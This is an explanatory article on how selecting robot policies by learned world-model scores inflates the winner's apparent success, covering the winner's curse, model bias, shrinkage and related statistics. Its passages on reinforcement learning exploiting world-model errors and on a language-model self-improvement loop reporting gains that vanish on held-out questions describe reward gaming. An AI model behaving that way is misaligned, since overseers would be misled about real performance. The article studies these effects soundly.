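# Goodhart effects when robot and driving policies are selected by learned world models

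## How a learned world model scores and selects policies

In robotics and automated driving, a policy is the program that turns a machine's observations into its next action. For a robot arm, the observation is usually a camera image together with an instruction such as "put the carrot on the plate", and the action is a small movement of the gripper. Most policies are now neural networks. Engineers save copies of the network, called checkpoints, during training, and the last checkpoint is not always the best. A team building a single policy therefore has to choose from dozens of candidates.

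A world model is a learned model that predicts what the sensors will observe after given actions. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo et al., 2026) traces the idea to model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent simulates possible futures to compare candidate actions before it acts. Roboticists traditionally used hand-written physics simulators for this. *Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin et al., 2026) says that those simulators simplify the laws of physics to keep the computation feasible, and that they model soft objects such as cloth poorly. A video world model instead learns from recordings to generate the frames that should follow, given recent camera frames and a sequence of actions.

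Developers can run each policy inside a learned world model, count how often it completes the task, and keep the policy with the highest count, all without moving a robot. But that policy is also more likely than the others to have a count that is too high.

### Why real trials are scarce

A real trial needs a robot, a prepared scene and usually a person to watch, and the objects have to go back to their starting positions after every attempt. Mei and colleagues name hardware and labour as the main expense. Some test stations automate the reset. For example, AutoEval, a pair of real-robot setups used in the evaluation of *World-Gymnast* (2026), runs a separate policy just to restore the scene.

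A team also needs about 750 trials of each policy to separate a 65% success rate from a 60% one by two standard errors. A typical academic comparison of three policies on seventeen tasks, with ten trials per policy on each task, takes 510 trials. At two minutes per trial, including resets, that is seventeen hours of uninterrupted robot time.

*WorldGym* (Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports that real evaluations can take days, while all of its simulated ones took less than an hour on a single graphics processor. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) reports more than 324,000 evaluation rollouts (a rollout is one run of a policy from a starting state) across seven world models and eight manipulation tasks. One robot working around the clock would need about 450 days to run that many trials at two minutes each.

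### One evaluation, step by step

WorldGym is a convenient example because its loop is simple and later work has reused it. Its evaluator has two parts, a world model and a judge. The world model is a diffusion model, which generates each frame by starting with random noise and removing it in steps, in this case ten. Quevedo and colleagues trained it on robot video with recorded actions from nine datasets.

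In one task, the policy must put a carrot on a plate. The evaluation begins with the first frame of a real trial and a written instruction. The policy receives both and outputs one or more actions. Of the policies in the study, OpenVLA outputs one action at a time and Octo outputs four. Each action is a list of seven numbers, six for the position of the gripper and one for whether it is open or closed. The world model takes the frames so far and the new actions, and generates one frame per action. The policy receives the newest generated frame as if a camera had taken it and outputs its next actions. This loop continues for about 40 frames.

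After the first pass, the policy acts only on generated frames. The world model conditions on the last twenty frames, so halfway through the rollout the original photograph has dropped out of its input too. If the carrot slides a little too easily into the gripper in frame 12, every later frame continues from a scene in which the robot is holding it.

When the rollout ends, the judge scores it. Quevedo and colleagues used GPT-4o, a general vision-language model from OpenAI. It receives frames from the rollout, the instruction and a scoring rule, and answers 1 for success, 0 for failure or, on tasks that allow partial credit, 0.5. They run the judge five times on each rollout and take the majority answer. The policy's world-model score is the average over all rollouts. Judges also make mistakes. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, Scardecchia and Yang (2026) checked a newer judge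 on 48 real episodes. It was right on 42, and all six errors were failures marked as successes.

### What WorldGym found

The developers of OpenVLA had already run the 510 real trials described above, on OpenVLA, Octo and a third policy, RT-1-X. For each trial, Quevedo and colleagues ran the same policy in the world model, starting from the first frame of the recording. The table gives the averages, with standard errors across the seventeen tasks.

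| Policy | Real success rate | WorldGym score |
|---|---|---|
| RT-1-X | 18.5% ± 4.0 | 15.5% ± 3.4 |
| Octo | 20.0% ± 5.3 | 23.8% ± 4.3 |
| OpenVLA | 70.6% ± 6.1 | 67.4% ± 4.9 |

The order is the same in both columns, and the correlation between real and simulated success across the 51 combinations of policy and task is 0.78, a good result for a model that starts from a single photograph. But only OpenVLA's lead really tests the ranking, and at 50 points it is so large that only a very bad evaluator would miss it. RT-1-X and Octo are 1.5 points apart in the real trials, well within the standard errors, so the trials don't establish which is better, and the matching order for that pair is little evidence that the model ranks policies correctly.

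Quevedo and colleagues also compared versions of the same policy. Larger and newer versions scored higher than smaller or older ones, consistent with earlier real-world experiments. They then trained two more policies from scratch and scored four checkpoints of each, between 2,000 and 18,000 training steps for one and between 10,000 and 60,000 for the other. Scores tended to rise with training. They compared these scores only with each checkpoint's prediction error on held-out data and ran no real trials, so the experiment doesn't show whether the highest-scoring checkpoint would have been the best on a robot.

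The generated robot arm moves as commanded, even under artificial single-axis commands absent from the training data, but what happens when the gripper touches an object is less reliable. Quevedo and colleagues say that realistic object interaction "remains challenging". Real and simulated results can differ widely on a single task. OpenVLA lifted a roll of white tape in 1 of 10 real trials and 6 of 10 simulated ones, while on the task with the carrot and the plate it succeeded in 8 real trials and 4 simulated ones. With only ten trials in each setting, chance could account for much of these differences, and the judge may also have contributed. Still, OpenVLA's real and simulated results differ by about 18 points on the average task and by only 3 points overall, because the errors in the two directions largely cancel.

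### What a score is made of

Let $J(\pi)$ be the real success rate of a policy $\pi$: the rate it would reach over unlimited real trials from the conditions it is meant for. Its world-model score is

$$\hat J(\pi) = J(\pi) + b(\pi) + \varepsilon(\pi).$$

The term $b(\pi)$ is model bias, the error that would remain after unlimited rollouts because the evaluator's physics or judging is wrong. The term $\varepsilon(\pi)$ is sampling noise, which comes from running a limited number of rollouts. It averages zero, and for $n$ independent pass-or-fail rollouts its standard error is $\sqrt{q(1-q)/n}$, where $q = J + b$ is the policy's success rate in the evaluator. With 170 rollouts and a success rate of 67%, the standard error is 3.6 percentage points. Running four times as many rollouts would halve it but would not change $b$.

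Nobody observes the bias $b$ directly. Octo scores 3.8 points higher in WorldGym than in real trials, but the real score is an estimate from 170 trials, so the gap includes sampling noise from both measurements as well as bias.

Bias also belongs to a policy as much as to a model. The same world model may render a slow, square grasp correctly and a hasty sideways push wrongly, and two policies that differ in how they grasp will then carry different biases. For ranking, this is what counts. The difference between two scores is

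$$\hat J(\pi_1) - \hat J(\pi_2) = [J(\pi_1) - J(\pi_2)] + [b(\pi_1) - b(\pi_2)] + [\varepsilon(\pi_1) - \varepsilon(\pi_2)],$$

and a bias that all candidates share drops out. An evaluator that is ten points too generous to everyone still puts them in the right order. Developers lean on this. Runway's *Accelerating robot policy evaluation*, a report by the video-generation company on its own world model, gives a correlation of 0.986 on one set of robot policies while treating accurate absolute success rates as work still to be done.

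A world model can rank two policies in the wrong order when its scores for them are biased by different amounts. Scardecchia and Yang ran the WorldGym tasks in five world models of their own, first with ten denoising steps per frame and then, to save computation, with two. At two steps, three of the five models wrongly ranked Octo above OpenVLA. The policies, starting frames and judge were the same as before, and each policy's score came from 510 rollouts, far too many for chance to reverse a real gap of 50 points. Using fewer denoising steps had changed the two policies' biases by different amounts.

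### How hard each use presses on the score

The same score can serve several purposes, and they differ in how strongly they favour candidates whose $b$ and $\varepsilon$ happen to be positive.

Reporting the score of a single policy fixed in advance involves no selection. The score may be wrong, and a biased evaluator may make it predictably too high or too low, but the error had no effect on which policy was chosen.

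Ranking checkpoints adds a selection step. There are few candidates, perhaps four or ten, but they are closely related and have similar real success rates, so a small scoring error can decide the winner. The winner's score then exceeds its true value on average, which statisticians call the winner's curse. A hyperparameter sweep involves the same selection among many more candidates. Twenty training configurations with ten checkpoints each give two hundred scores, and luck tends to inflate the highest of two hundred scores more than the highest of four.

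In planning, selection happens while the robot is operating. From the current state, a planner proposes many action sequences, runs each through the world model, executes the beginning of the best one, and repeats the process a moment later. *WorldModelGym*, a benchmark from the AI company Reka, lists planning as a standard use of world models, along with training and lookahead during deployment. The candidates in planning are raw action sequences rather than policies. They include sequences that no trained policy would produce, and the world model's training recordings may contain nothing like them.

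Of the ways to select a policy, reinforcement learning puts the most optimization pressure on the world model. In *World-Gymnast*, robot policies train inside a video world model, and a vision-language model supplies the reward. Each update changes the policy slightly towards whatever raised the reward. In a sweep, an error in the world model matters only if one of the candidates happens to benefit from it, but reinforcement learning rewards a policy that stumbles on an error and so trains it to exploit that error further. This can lead to model exploitation, where a behaviour gains score only because the world model is wrong. For example, the robot might brush against a carrot and the world model might render the contact as a firm grip.

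*How Should World Models Be Evaluated?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar ordering in its eight-level ladder of evidence. The second-highest level is agreement on the ranking of fixed policies, and the highest is improvement of real decisions through planning or training. The paper defines the exploitability gap of a policy optimised inside the model as its return in the model minus its return in reality. In the notation above, this gap is the $b$ of the selected policy.

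### Goodhart's law and the limits of a good correlation

The general form of this problem is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who worked at the Bank of England. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, he observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities use it for control. Economists had found stable relations between money, incomes and interest rates in past data, but those relations broke down when policymakers began using them to set policy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the best-known version in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

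The measure is the world model's score, $\hat J$, and the goal is real success, $J$. A policy can score high because it is good, because model bias inflates its score, or by chance, and choosing the highest score favours all three. The score may track real success closely among candidates before selection. The Goodhart effect is the weakening of this relationship among the selected policies.

A correlation of 0.78 on ready-made policies is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, partly because the candidates differ so much in performance. When the correlation is calculated separately for each policy from the single-task results that Quevedo and colleagues publish, it is about 0.52 for RT-1-X, 0.47 for Octo and 0.44 for OpenVLA. Much of the pooled figure reflects the 50-point gap between OpenVLA and the other two. Some of the drop is sampling noise, since each task had only ten trials. But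 a developer choosing among checkpoints of one policy has no such gap to rely on, and errors that barely affected the comparison of three very different policies can determine which checkpoint is selected. Other common measures of agreement, such as the share of policy pairs ranked in the right order, also depend on the choice of test policies.

Optimisation also creates new policies, whereas a correlation describes the evaluator's errors only on tested behaviour. Yu and colleagues point out that WorldGym and similar studies mostly rank fixed policies, and that an optimiser can drive a policy into situations that none of those policies reached. An evaluator could rank every existing policy perfectly and still give the top score to the first policy trained against it that learns to exploit an artefact. Their proposed benchmark therefore includes both fixed policies of weak, medium and strong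 ability and policies optimised inside the world model under test.

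## Choosing the highest score among many candidates

The winner's curse arises even when an evaluator is right on average about every policy, so that $b(\pi) = 0$ for every candidate and the only error is sampling noise.

If fifty checkpoints would each succeed in 60% of real trials, and each is scored on 50 rollouts, the standard error of each score is $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4/50}$, or 6.9 percentage points. Any one checkpoint has about a 10% chance of scoring 70% or more, and the chance that at least one of the fifty does is above 99%. The highest score averages about 76%, so a developer who reports it overstates that checkpoint's success rate by nearly 16 points on average.

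The lowest score averages about 44%. Anyone who saw fifty scores ranging from 44% to 76% could easily conclude that some of these identical checkpoints were much better than others. *Inference for Losers* (Andrews, Bowen and colleagues, 2022) describes the same pattern in league tables of neighbourhoods and firms, where estimates are too high at the top and too low at the bottom.

With 2,000 rollouts per checkpoint, the standard error falls to 1.1 points and the highest score averages about 62.5%, but this takes 100,000 rollouts in total instead of 2,500.

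### Why the highest score is too high, and by how much

Let $w$ be the checkpoint with the highest score and $t$ the one with the highest true success rate. Then

$$\hat J(w) - J(w) \;\ge\; \hat J(w) - J(t) \;\ge\; \hat J(t) - J(t).$$

No candidate has a higher true rate than $t$, which gives the left-hand inequality, and no candidate has a higher score than $w$, which gives the right-hand one. Luck in the scoring doesn't affect which checkpoint is $t$, so the error in its score averages zero. The error in the winner's score therefore averages at least zero.

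This proof appears in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019), which draw on a 2006 paper by the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler. Smith and Winkler named the effect the optimizer's curse. In 1984, Harrison and March had described "postdecision surprise", the difference between a decision's actual and estimated results. Someone who always takes the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed on average, even if every estimate is unbiased.

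The proof gives only the direction of the error. To find its size, suppose that $N$ candidates have the same true rate $\mu$ and independent scores. The highest score is below a value $v$ only if all $N$ scores are, which happens with probability $F(v)^N$, where $F(v)$ is the probability that a single score is below $v$. If the noise is normal with standard error $\sigma$, the highest score averages $\mu + \sigma m_N$, where $m_N$ is the average of the largest of $N$ standard normal draws.

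The tail of the bell curve gives a rough formula for $m_N$. The chance that a draw exceeds $z$ falls roughly as $e^{-z^2/2}$, and the largest of $N$ draws should lie near the level that one draw in $N$ exceeds. Setting $e^{-z^2/2} = 1/N$ gives $z = \sqrt{2 \ln N}$. The table compares this estimate with the exact value and applies the exact value to checkpoints with a true rate of 60% and 50 rollouts each.

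| Checkpoints | $m_N$ | $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$ | Average highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.67 | 67% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 71% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 2.80 | 76% |
| 200 | 2.75 | 3.26 | 79% |

The square root overestimates the excess for any number of candidates, and badly for a handful, but it correctly describes how the excess grows. That growth is very slow, and going from 50 checkpoints to 200 adds only about three points. The number of rollouts per candidate matters more, since quadrupling it halves the excess. If a team's rollout budget is fixed, adding candidates increases the excess both directly and by leaving fewer rollouts for each candidate.

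The highest score overstates the winner's true value most when the candidates are equally good. The overstatement is small only when one candidate is much better than the rest, because that candidate usually wins without a lucky score. Smith and Winkler simulated three options whose true values were one standard error apart, and the winner's score exceeded its true value by 0.54 standard errors on average. This figure comes from their 2007 correction; the original paper printed 0.22 because of a mistake in the simulation. With 50 rollouts each, three checkpoints with true success rates of 53%, 60% and 67% are about as far apart as those options. A developer choosing among them would pick the best one 73% of the time and still overstate the winner's success rate by almost four points on average.

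### How much of the winner's lead is real

Real checkpoints do differ, so suppose that the true rates of the fifty checkpoints follow a normal distribution around 60% with a standard deviation $\tau$ of 5 points. The variance of the scores is then 73, the sum of 25 from true differences and 48 from sampling noise. The standard deviation of the scores is 8.5 points, and the highest of fifty averages about 79%.

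To find out how good that checkpoint really is, consider how true rates relate to scores across all candidates. The noise is independent of the true rate, so the covariance between score and true rate is just $\tau^2$, and the regression line that predicts the true rate from the score has slope

$$\lambda = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}, \qquad E[J \mid \hat J] = \mu + \lambda(\hat J - \mu).$$

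Statisticians call $\lambda$ the shrinkage factor. Here it is 25/73, or 0.34, so only about a third of any checkpoint's lead over the average is real. The winner leads by 19 points, of which between six and seven are real, so its true rate averages about 67%. The remaining 13 points or so are the winner's curse. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives this excess in closed form as $\sigma\sqrt{1-\lambda}\,m_N$, which also comes to about 13 points.

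The developer's estimate is badly wrong, but the winner is still a good choice, almost seven points better than the average checkpoint. The best of the fifty has a true success rate of about 71% on average, so the regret, the success rate lost by not picking it, is about five points. More rollouts reduce both the excess and the regret.

| Rollouts per checkpoint | Winner's score | Winner's true rate | Excess (points) | Regret (points) |
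|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 79.2% | 66.6% | 12.6 | 4.7 |
| 200 | 73.7% | 69.2% | 4.4 | 2.0 |
| 2,000 | 71.5% | 71.0% | 0.5 | 0.3 |

In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) distinguish two definitions of the winner's curse. The selective curse is the winner's score minus the winner's own true value, which is 13 points in the first row. The global curse is the winner's score minus the true value of the best available option, which is 8 points. The 5-point difference between them is the regret. Here, "winner's curse" means the selective version, because that is the one a developer needs to predict how the chosen policy will do on a robot.

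The distinction affects which correction to use. Berman and colleagues simulated experiments with two options and between 20 and 100 observations, and no method was best for every target. For regret, they recommend taking the option with the highest uncorrected average over all the data. Regret depends only on which option the developer picks, and subtracting 13 points from every score would not change the ranking. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, similarly criticize existing corrections for repairing the estimate without helping to find a better policy when the selected one is poor.

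### Shared starting states and similar checkpoints

When a world model scores checkpoints, the noise in their scores is usually correlated, not independent as assumed so far, because developers can start all the checkpoints from the same recorded frames. If those frames happen to show easy scenes, with the carrot close to the gripper, every score goes up.

Like a shared bias, shared noise doesn't affect the ranking. If half of the noise variance in the example is shared, only the other half obscures the true differences, so $\lambda$ rises from 0.34 to 0.51. The winner scores about 76% on average and truly achieves 68%, and the regret falls from almost five points to about three. Using the same starting frames for every checkpoint is therefore good practice for choosing between them. However, the shared noise still moves all fifty scores up or down together by a typical 4.9 points, which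 can't be detected by comparing the scores with one another.

Checkpoints from the same training run also share noise because they behave much alike. Two saved a thousand steps apart tend to succeed and fail from the same frames. Fifty such checkpoints have fewer separate chances to get lucky than fifty unrelated policies, so the formula with $N = 50$ overstates the curse. But their true rates are also closer together. If those rates vary by only 2 points instead of 5, then even with half of the noise shared, $\lambda$ is 4/28 and six-sevenths of the winner's lead is luck. The developer is then choosing almost at random, but has little to lose because the candidates are nearly equal.

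### Many rounds on the same test

Development rarely stops after one selection. A team picks the best checkpoint, changes the training data or a setting, compares the new checkpoints with the previous best, and repeats this for months, often with the same starting frames.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect of such repetition. Their candidates are written instructions for a language model, not robot policies, but the selection step is the same. In each round, the model proposes four rewrites of its instructions. The program scores them on a small fixed set of questions and keeps the best one if it beats the current version. Hu and Tang also scored versions on 600 held-out questions not used for selection. In a study whose plan they fixed in advance, the final version's score on the selection questions exceeded its held-out accuracy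 by 13 to 20 points when there were 16 selection questions, and by 1 to 5 points when there were 256. On one task, sorting bank customers' queries, the reported gain with 16 selection questions was 12.5 points, but held-out accuracy ended 0.6 points below where it started, a difference well within the noise.

One reason for the large gap is that most proposed changes were bad. After the first rewrite, only 4 to 39% of proposals improved on the current version, depending on the setting. A keep-if-better rule then mostly accepts changes that scored well by chance, even when it considers only one candidate at a time. For example, the rule accepts a change that makes things worse by one standard error only when noise makes it look like an improvement. In those cases, the measured gain is too high by about 1.5 standard errors on average.

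Reusing the questions also causes what Hu and Tang call lock-in. Once a lucky version becomes the current one, later candidates have to beat its inflated score. A candidate without the same luck has to be better by more than that inflation to be accepted. This limits further inflation, because lucky candidates also have to beat the higher score, but it may block real improvements. Hu and Tang's data are consistent with this account but don't prove it.

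Drawing new questions every round removes the inflated threshold for accepting a proposal, but then nothing prevents a slow decline. If all proposals are slightly harmful and the test is too small to detect it, the loop keeps accepting those that score well by luck. It reports a gain each time while true performance falls. In the one setting where Hu and Tang redrew the questions each round, the final gain was no higher.

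Stricter acceptance rules did not help much either. Choosing on half of the questions and confirming on the other half ended 1.6 points behind the plain keep-if-better rule, a difference that could be chance. A small audit at the end did make the reported gain more accurate. Scoring the first and latest versions on 64 questions never used for selection removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. The audit took 128 evaluations, a tenth of what a loop with 16 questions uses on its candidates. The remaining error is still about as large as a typical gain, so an audit of this size can detect a large overestimate but can't confirm a small improvement.

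Hu and Tang's scoring rules are deterministic, but robot rollouts add randomness. Hu and Tang expect such noise to enlarge the curse when the noise differs between candidates.

Robotics researchers also select policies on the same test they report, though few say so as openly as Zhu, ElMallah and colleagues (2026) do in *WireCraft*, a benchmark in which simulated robots handle wires and cables. It uses a hand-written physics simulator rather than a learned world model, but the statistics of selection are the same. For the task of plugging in a connector, Zhu and colleagues had between 5 and 23 checkpoints of each policy trained on demonstrations. They kept the three that most often brought the connector to the socket and reported the best of those. They state in an appendix that they chose on "the evaluation rollouts themselves" and call the results an "optimistic, best-observed estimate".

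The best checkpoint of ACT, one of the policies, reached the socket in 61% of 64 rollouts. If all twenty ACT checkpoints had been equally good, the highest of their scores would be about 11 points too high on average. The checkpoints clearly differed (even the three retained scored 44%, 55% and 61%), so the true excess is probably smaller. Zhu and colleagues note that they did not select on the stricter measure, full insertion, but some luck will still carry over to that measure because a rollout has to reach the socket before it can insert anything. On the benchmark's other two tasks, they evaluated the last checkpoint of the demonstration-trained policies, which avoids the problem but may miss a better checkpoint.

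### Correcting the winner's score

The simplest correction is to run the winner again and report only the new rollouts. In the example with 50 rollouts per checkpoint, 400 new rollouts would estimate the winner's rate with a standard error of 2.4 points and add 16% to the total compute. This method requires no assumption about the shape of the noise or the spread of true rates, but the new rollouts must be independent of the selection. If they use new random seeds but the same starting frames, the new score still includes any luck the checkpoint had with those frames, so the frames should be new as well. A developer who dislikes the new score and moves on to the runner-up, then to the third, is selecting again. New rollouts also don't remove the world model's bias, which only real trials reserved for that purpose can reveal.

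A team that can't collect new data can split what it has, choosing a policy on one part and estimating its performance on the other, but choosing from less data makes the choice worse. In *Inference on Winners*, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023) simulated a choice among thirteen job-training sites and found that selecting on half the data lowered the true benefit of the selected site by over a quarter. A team using a world model can mostly avoid this trade-off because generating more rollouts takes only computing time, as long as there are unused starting frames.

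Shrinkage needs no extra rollouts. The developer estimates $\tau^2$ by taking the variance of the fifty scores and subtracting the variance expected from sampling noise (73 minus 48 in the example). The developer then computes $\lambda$ and uses it to pull every score towards the group mean, which lowers the winner's score from 79% to 67%. This score needs no separate adjustment for having won, because the calculation already uses all the scores that determined the winner. The order stays the same if every checkpoint had the same number of rollouts, but scores based on fewer rollouts shrink more, which can change the winner.

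Shrinkage assumes that the true rates are roughly draws from one bell curve. With only four or five checkpoints, the estimate of $\tau^2$ is mostly noise. Shrinkage pulls a checkpoint that is far better than the others down too far, and a training run that collapsed halfway can distort the mean and spread used for every checkpoint. Hu and Tang found lopsided effects of this kind, with occasional catastrophic rewrites. Andrews and colleagues tested shrinkage on data about economic mobility in American neighbourhoods, where the bell curve fits imperfectly. It reduced the winner's curse without removing it, and intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so between 1% and just over 80% of the time, depending on the city.

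Andrews and colleagues' own method makes no assumption about how the true rates are distributed. Because the winner's score must have beaten the runner-up's, the method treats it as a draw from a normal distribution with everything below the runner-up's score cut off. It then estimates the winner's true rate as the value that would make the observed score the median of that truncated distribution. This estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, whichever checkpoint won. The method requires roughly normal scores with known standard errors, which is reasonable for 50 rollouts at 60% but not for 10 rollouts at 95%.

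The size of the correction depends on the winner's lead. Suppose the winner scores 79%, with a standard error of 6.9 points. The corrected estimate is 78% if the runner-up has 69%, but only 64% if the runner-up has 77%, because a narrow win is much more likely to be due to luck. In the second case, the 95% interval runs from below zero to about 90%, which is too wide to be useful. Wins will usually be this narrow, since checkpoints from one run often have nearly equal scores. Because the interval can be this wide, Andrews and colleagues recommend a hybrid method that caps its width and guarantees its accuracy only on average over all possible winners. Berman and colleagues found the hybrid's intervals wider than necessary in their simulations.

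The job-training data also include a disappointment that selection doesn't explain. In the 1980s, an American trial of training for high-school dropouts found little effect on earnings at twelve of its thirteen sites. At the other, in San Jose, participants earned over $6,500 more than the control group in the third and fourth years. The government then had the programme copied at twelve new sites, where the estimated effect was slightly negative. San Jose's lead had been so large that correcting for the winner's curse changed its estimate by at most $3, and Andrews and colleagues concluded that the effects at the old and new sites really were different. The same reasoning applies to a policy that clearly wins in the world model and then fails on the robot. If its score is still far above the real one after correcting for selection, sampling noise in the rollouts is not the explanation.

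## Why more simulated rollouts do not remove model bias

In the earlier example of fifty checkpoints, true success rates are spread around 60% with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the developer had unlimited rollouts, sampling noise would disappear, leaving only the world model's bias for each checkpoint. Suppose these biases average zero, have a standard deviation of 7 points and are unrelated to the true rates.

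The bias variance of 49 replaces a sampling variance of 48 with 50 rollouts per checkpoint, so the result is nearly the same. The winner scores about 79% but truly achieves about 67%. However, the corrections that worked for sampling noise now fail. New rollouts of the winner would have lowered its score to 67% on average when the error was sampling noise, but now they give 79% every time. Shrinkage also leaves the score at 79%, because there is no sampling variance to subtract.

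With a limited number of rollouts, the developer has both problems at once.

| Rollouts per checkpoint | Winner's score | Winner's true rate | Excess (points) | Regret (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 84.8% | 65.1% | 19.8 | 6.2 |
| 200 | 80.9% | 66.1% | 14.8 | 5.2 |
| 2,000 | 79.5% | 66.5% | 13.0 | 4.8 |
| Unlimited | 79.3% | 66.5% | 12.8 | 4.7 |

Going from 50 to 2,000 rollouts lowers the regret by 1.4 points, and further rollouts barely reduce it. Researchers who use simulation to design factories and queues have long dealt with the same two sources of error. *Data-driven Ranking and Selection under Input Uncertainty* (2017) distinguishes the error due to finite simulation runs from the error due to fitting the simulator to finite real data, and warns that selection procedures can lose their guarantees if they ignore the fitting error.

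### The usual reasons for trusting a model

A developer might try to rule out such errors by testing the model's accuracy or by training a second model to check the first. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examines whether these checks work for problems where each case needs a single decision, such as which discount to offer a customer. Analysts fit a model to past cases, choose the option with the best predicted outcome for each new case, and then report the model's predictions as the new policy's benefit.

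Bastani and colleagues searched ten years of the journal *Management Science* to see how common this is. They used a language model to screen 875 titles and abstracts, then read the 111 papers that remained. They found 55 that estimated a model, optimised decisions with it and reported an improvement. All but two measured the improvement with a model, and 35 of those 53 used the same model they had optimised with. Only nine gave a confidence interval, and none of the intervals accounted for the optimisation.

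Many of the papers offered no defence of the method. Bastani and colleagues sort the defences they did find into four kinds:

- The model is accurate on held-out data, stable when retrained on resampled data, and well calibrated (outcomes it rates at 70% happen about 70% of the time).
- Past decisions were random, so the options can be compared fairly.
- The model family is flexible enough to contain the true relationship.
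- The analysts split the data, training one model to choose the policy and another to evaluate it.

Robot developers can make similar arguments, pointing to low prediction error on held-out video or to a second world model trained on separate recordings.

Splitting the data reduces the effect of random errors. Let $R(x,t)$ be the evaluation model's predicted outcome for case $x$ under decision $t$, minus the true expected outcome. The error in a policy's estimated value is the average of $R$ over the decisions the policy makes. If $R$ comes only from noise in the training data, a second model trained on other data has unrelated errors, which average out. But any error that both models share remains, and the policy has been chosen to benefit from it.

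### How a second model repeats the first one's error

Models from a family that is too simple share errors even when each is fitted to unlimited data. The first example that Bastani and colleagues construct can be adapted to a robot arm whose output rises in proportion to its speed up to 99% of the maximum, then drops to zero at full speed because the gripper loses its hold. Past runs covered all speeds equally, and an analyst fits a straight line through zero to them. The line's typical (root-mean-square) error is only about 6% of peak output. But the line is highest at full speed, where it predicts 99.5% of peak output and the arm delivers nothing. Another unlimited set of runs would give the same line, so splitting the data doesn't help.

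A more flexible model family avoids this error but needs regularisation, which restrains a model's estimates where data are thin. In the second example, a refugee's job outcome is $bx$ plus noise, where $x$ measures personal background and averages zero. The town has no effect, but nearly all past refugees went to town B rather than town A, so the data give little evidence about whether background matters in both towns or only in B. Ridge regression, a standard method, penalises large coefficients and so spreads an effect across several small ones. Here it assigns half of the effect to a coefficient shared by both towns and half to a coefficient that applies only in B.

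The model's predictions are correct for B, but for A it predicts $bx/2$. Refugees with a negative $x$ therefore seem to do only half as badly in A as in B, so the optimised policy sends them to A. The predicted gain averages $b/(2\sqrt{2\pi})$, or about $0.2b$ per refugee, but the true gain is zero. A model trained on fresh data splits the effect in the same way and predicts the same gain. This example satisfies all four defences. Enough data from A would remove the error, but until then it barely affects the model's measured accuracy, because so few past cases come from A.

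### Refugee matching

Bastani and colleagues then tested a realistic case, an algorithm published in 2018 that assigns refugees to American cities where they are likely to find work. Published estimates of the employment gain from such matching range from 22% to 75%. The researchers built an artificial population with similar characteristics and 43 locations. Each refugee's chance of employment was the average of a personal effect and a location effect, with no interaction between them. Since every location was also filled to capacity, no assignment could raise the expected employment rate.

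They trained models on 33,000 artificial refugees, used the models to assign 1,000 new refugees, and repeated the assignment 250 times. The method from the 2018 work, based on boosted decision trees, produced false gains of around 60%, and two other kinds of model produced smaller ones. Evaluating the assignments with models retrained on resampled data reduced the false gain for the boosted trees but left it large, and did not reduce it at all for one of the other models.

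The simulation shows that this kind of evaluation can report a large gain when there is none, not that refugee matching fails in reality. Several of the algorithm's developers have since checked it against real outcomes in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026). They used refugees who had happened to go where the algorithm would have sent them, and gave more weight to those whose placement had been unlikely. On the original data, where 33.7% of refugees found work, the model predicted a gain of 13.2 percentage points and this check gave 14.2. The 95% interval for the check ran from −0.4 to 28.8 points, so on its own it can't exclude a gain of zero or one twice as large. Most of their other variants gave statistically significant gains.

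Bansak and colleagues found no sign of a winner's curse. They suggest that regularisation may have made their model too cautious by pulling its predictions for different cities towards each other. Regularisation can therefore bias an estimate in either direction. A developer can't tell the direction from the model's accuracy and needs real outcomes to find out.

### From single decisions to control

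The theorems in Bastani and colleagues cover single decisions, whereas a robot policy makes dozens in a row, and each one changes what the robot sees next. The basic argument applies however many steps produced the score, but the size of the error doesn't transfer to robot policies. The refugee algorithm could exploit a separate error for each of 1,000 people, while a developer choosing among fifty checkpoints can exploit only the total error in one checkpoint's score. Planning and reinforcement learning give the optimiser much more freedom to exploit errors than choosing among checkpoints does.

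Feedback between steps also creates bias. Suppose a task needs ten steps in a row to succeed, each with a true probability of 90%, and a model is equally likely to estimate 80% for every step or 100% for every step. Its estimate for a single step is right on average, but its estimate for the whole task is either 11% or 100%, which averages 55%, while the true success rate is 35%. Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and variance approximation in value function estimates*, derived approximate formulas for the bias and variance that model errors cause in estimates of long-run value, and tested them on a mail-order firm's customer records.

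Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, proved a version of the result for robot control. They trained policies in physics simulators with randomly drawn masses, friction and other parameters. Let $\hat J_n(\theta)$ be the average return of a policy with parameters $\theta$ in $n$ such simulators, and $J(\theta)$ its average return over the whole range of possible simulators. Then

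$$E\left[\max_\theta \hat J_n(\theta)\right] - \max_\theta J(\theta) \;\ge\; 0.$$

The difference is called the simulation optimization bias. It is the global form of the winner's curse, with the randomness coming from the simulators instead of the rollouts. The bias shrinks or stays the same as the number of simulators, $n$, increases. A developer with one world model has $n = 1$ no matter how many rollouts the model generates. Even a large $n$ helps only if the real robot lies within the range that the simulators cover.

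### Four forms of the Goodhart effect

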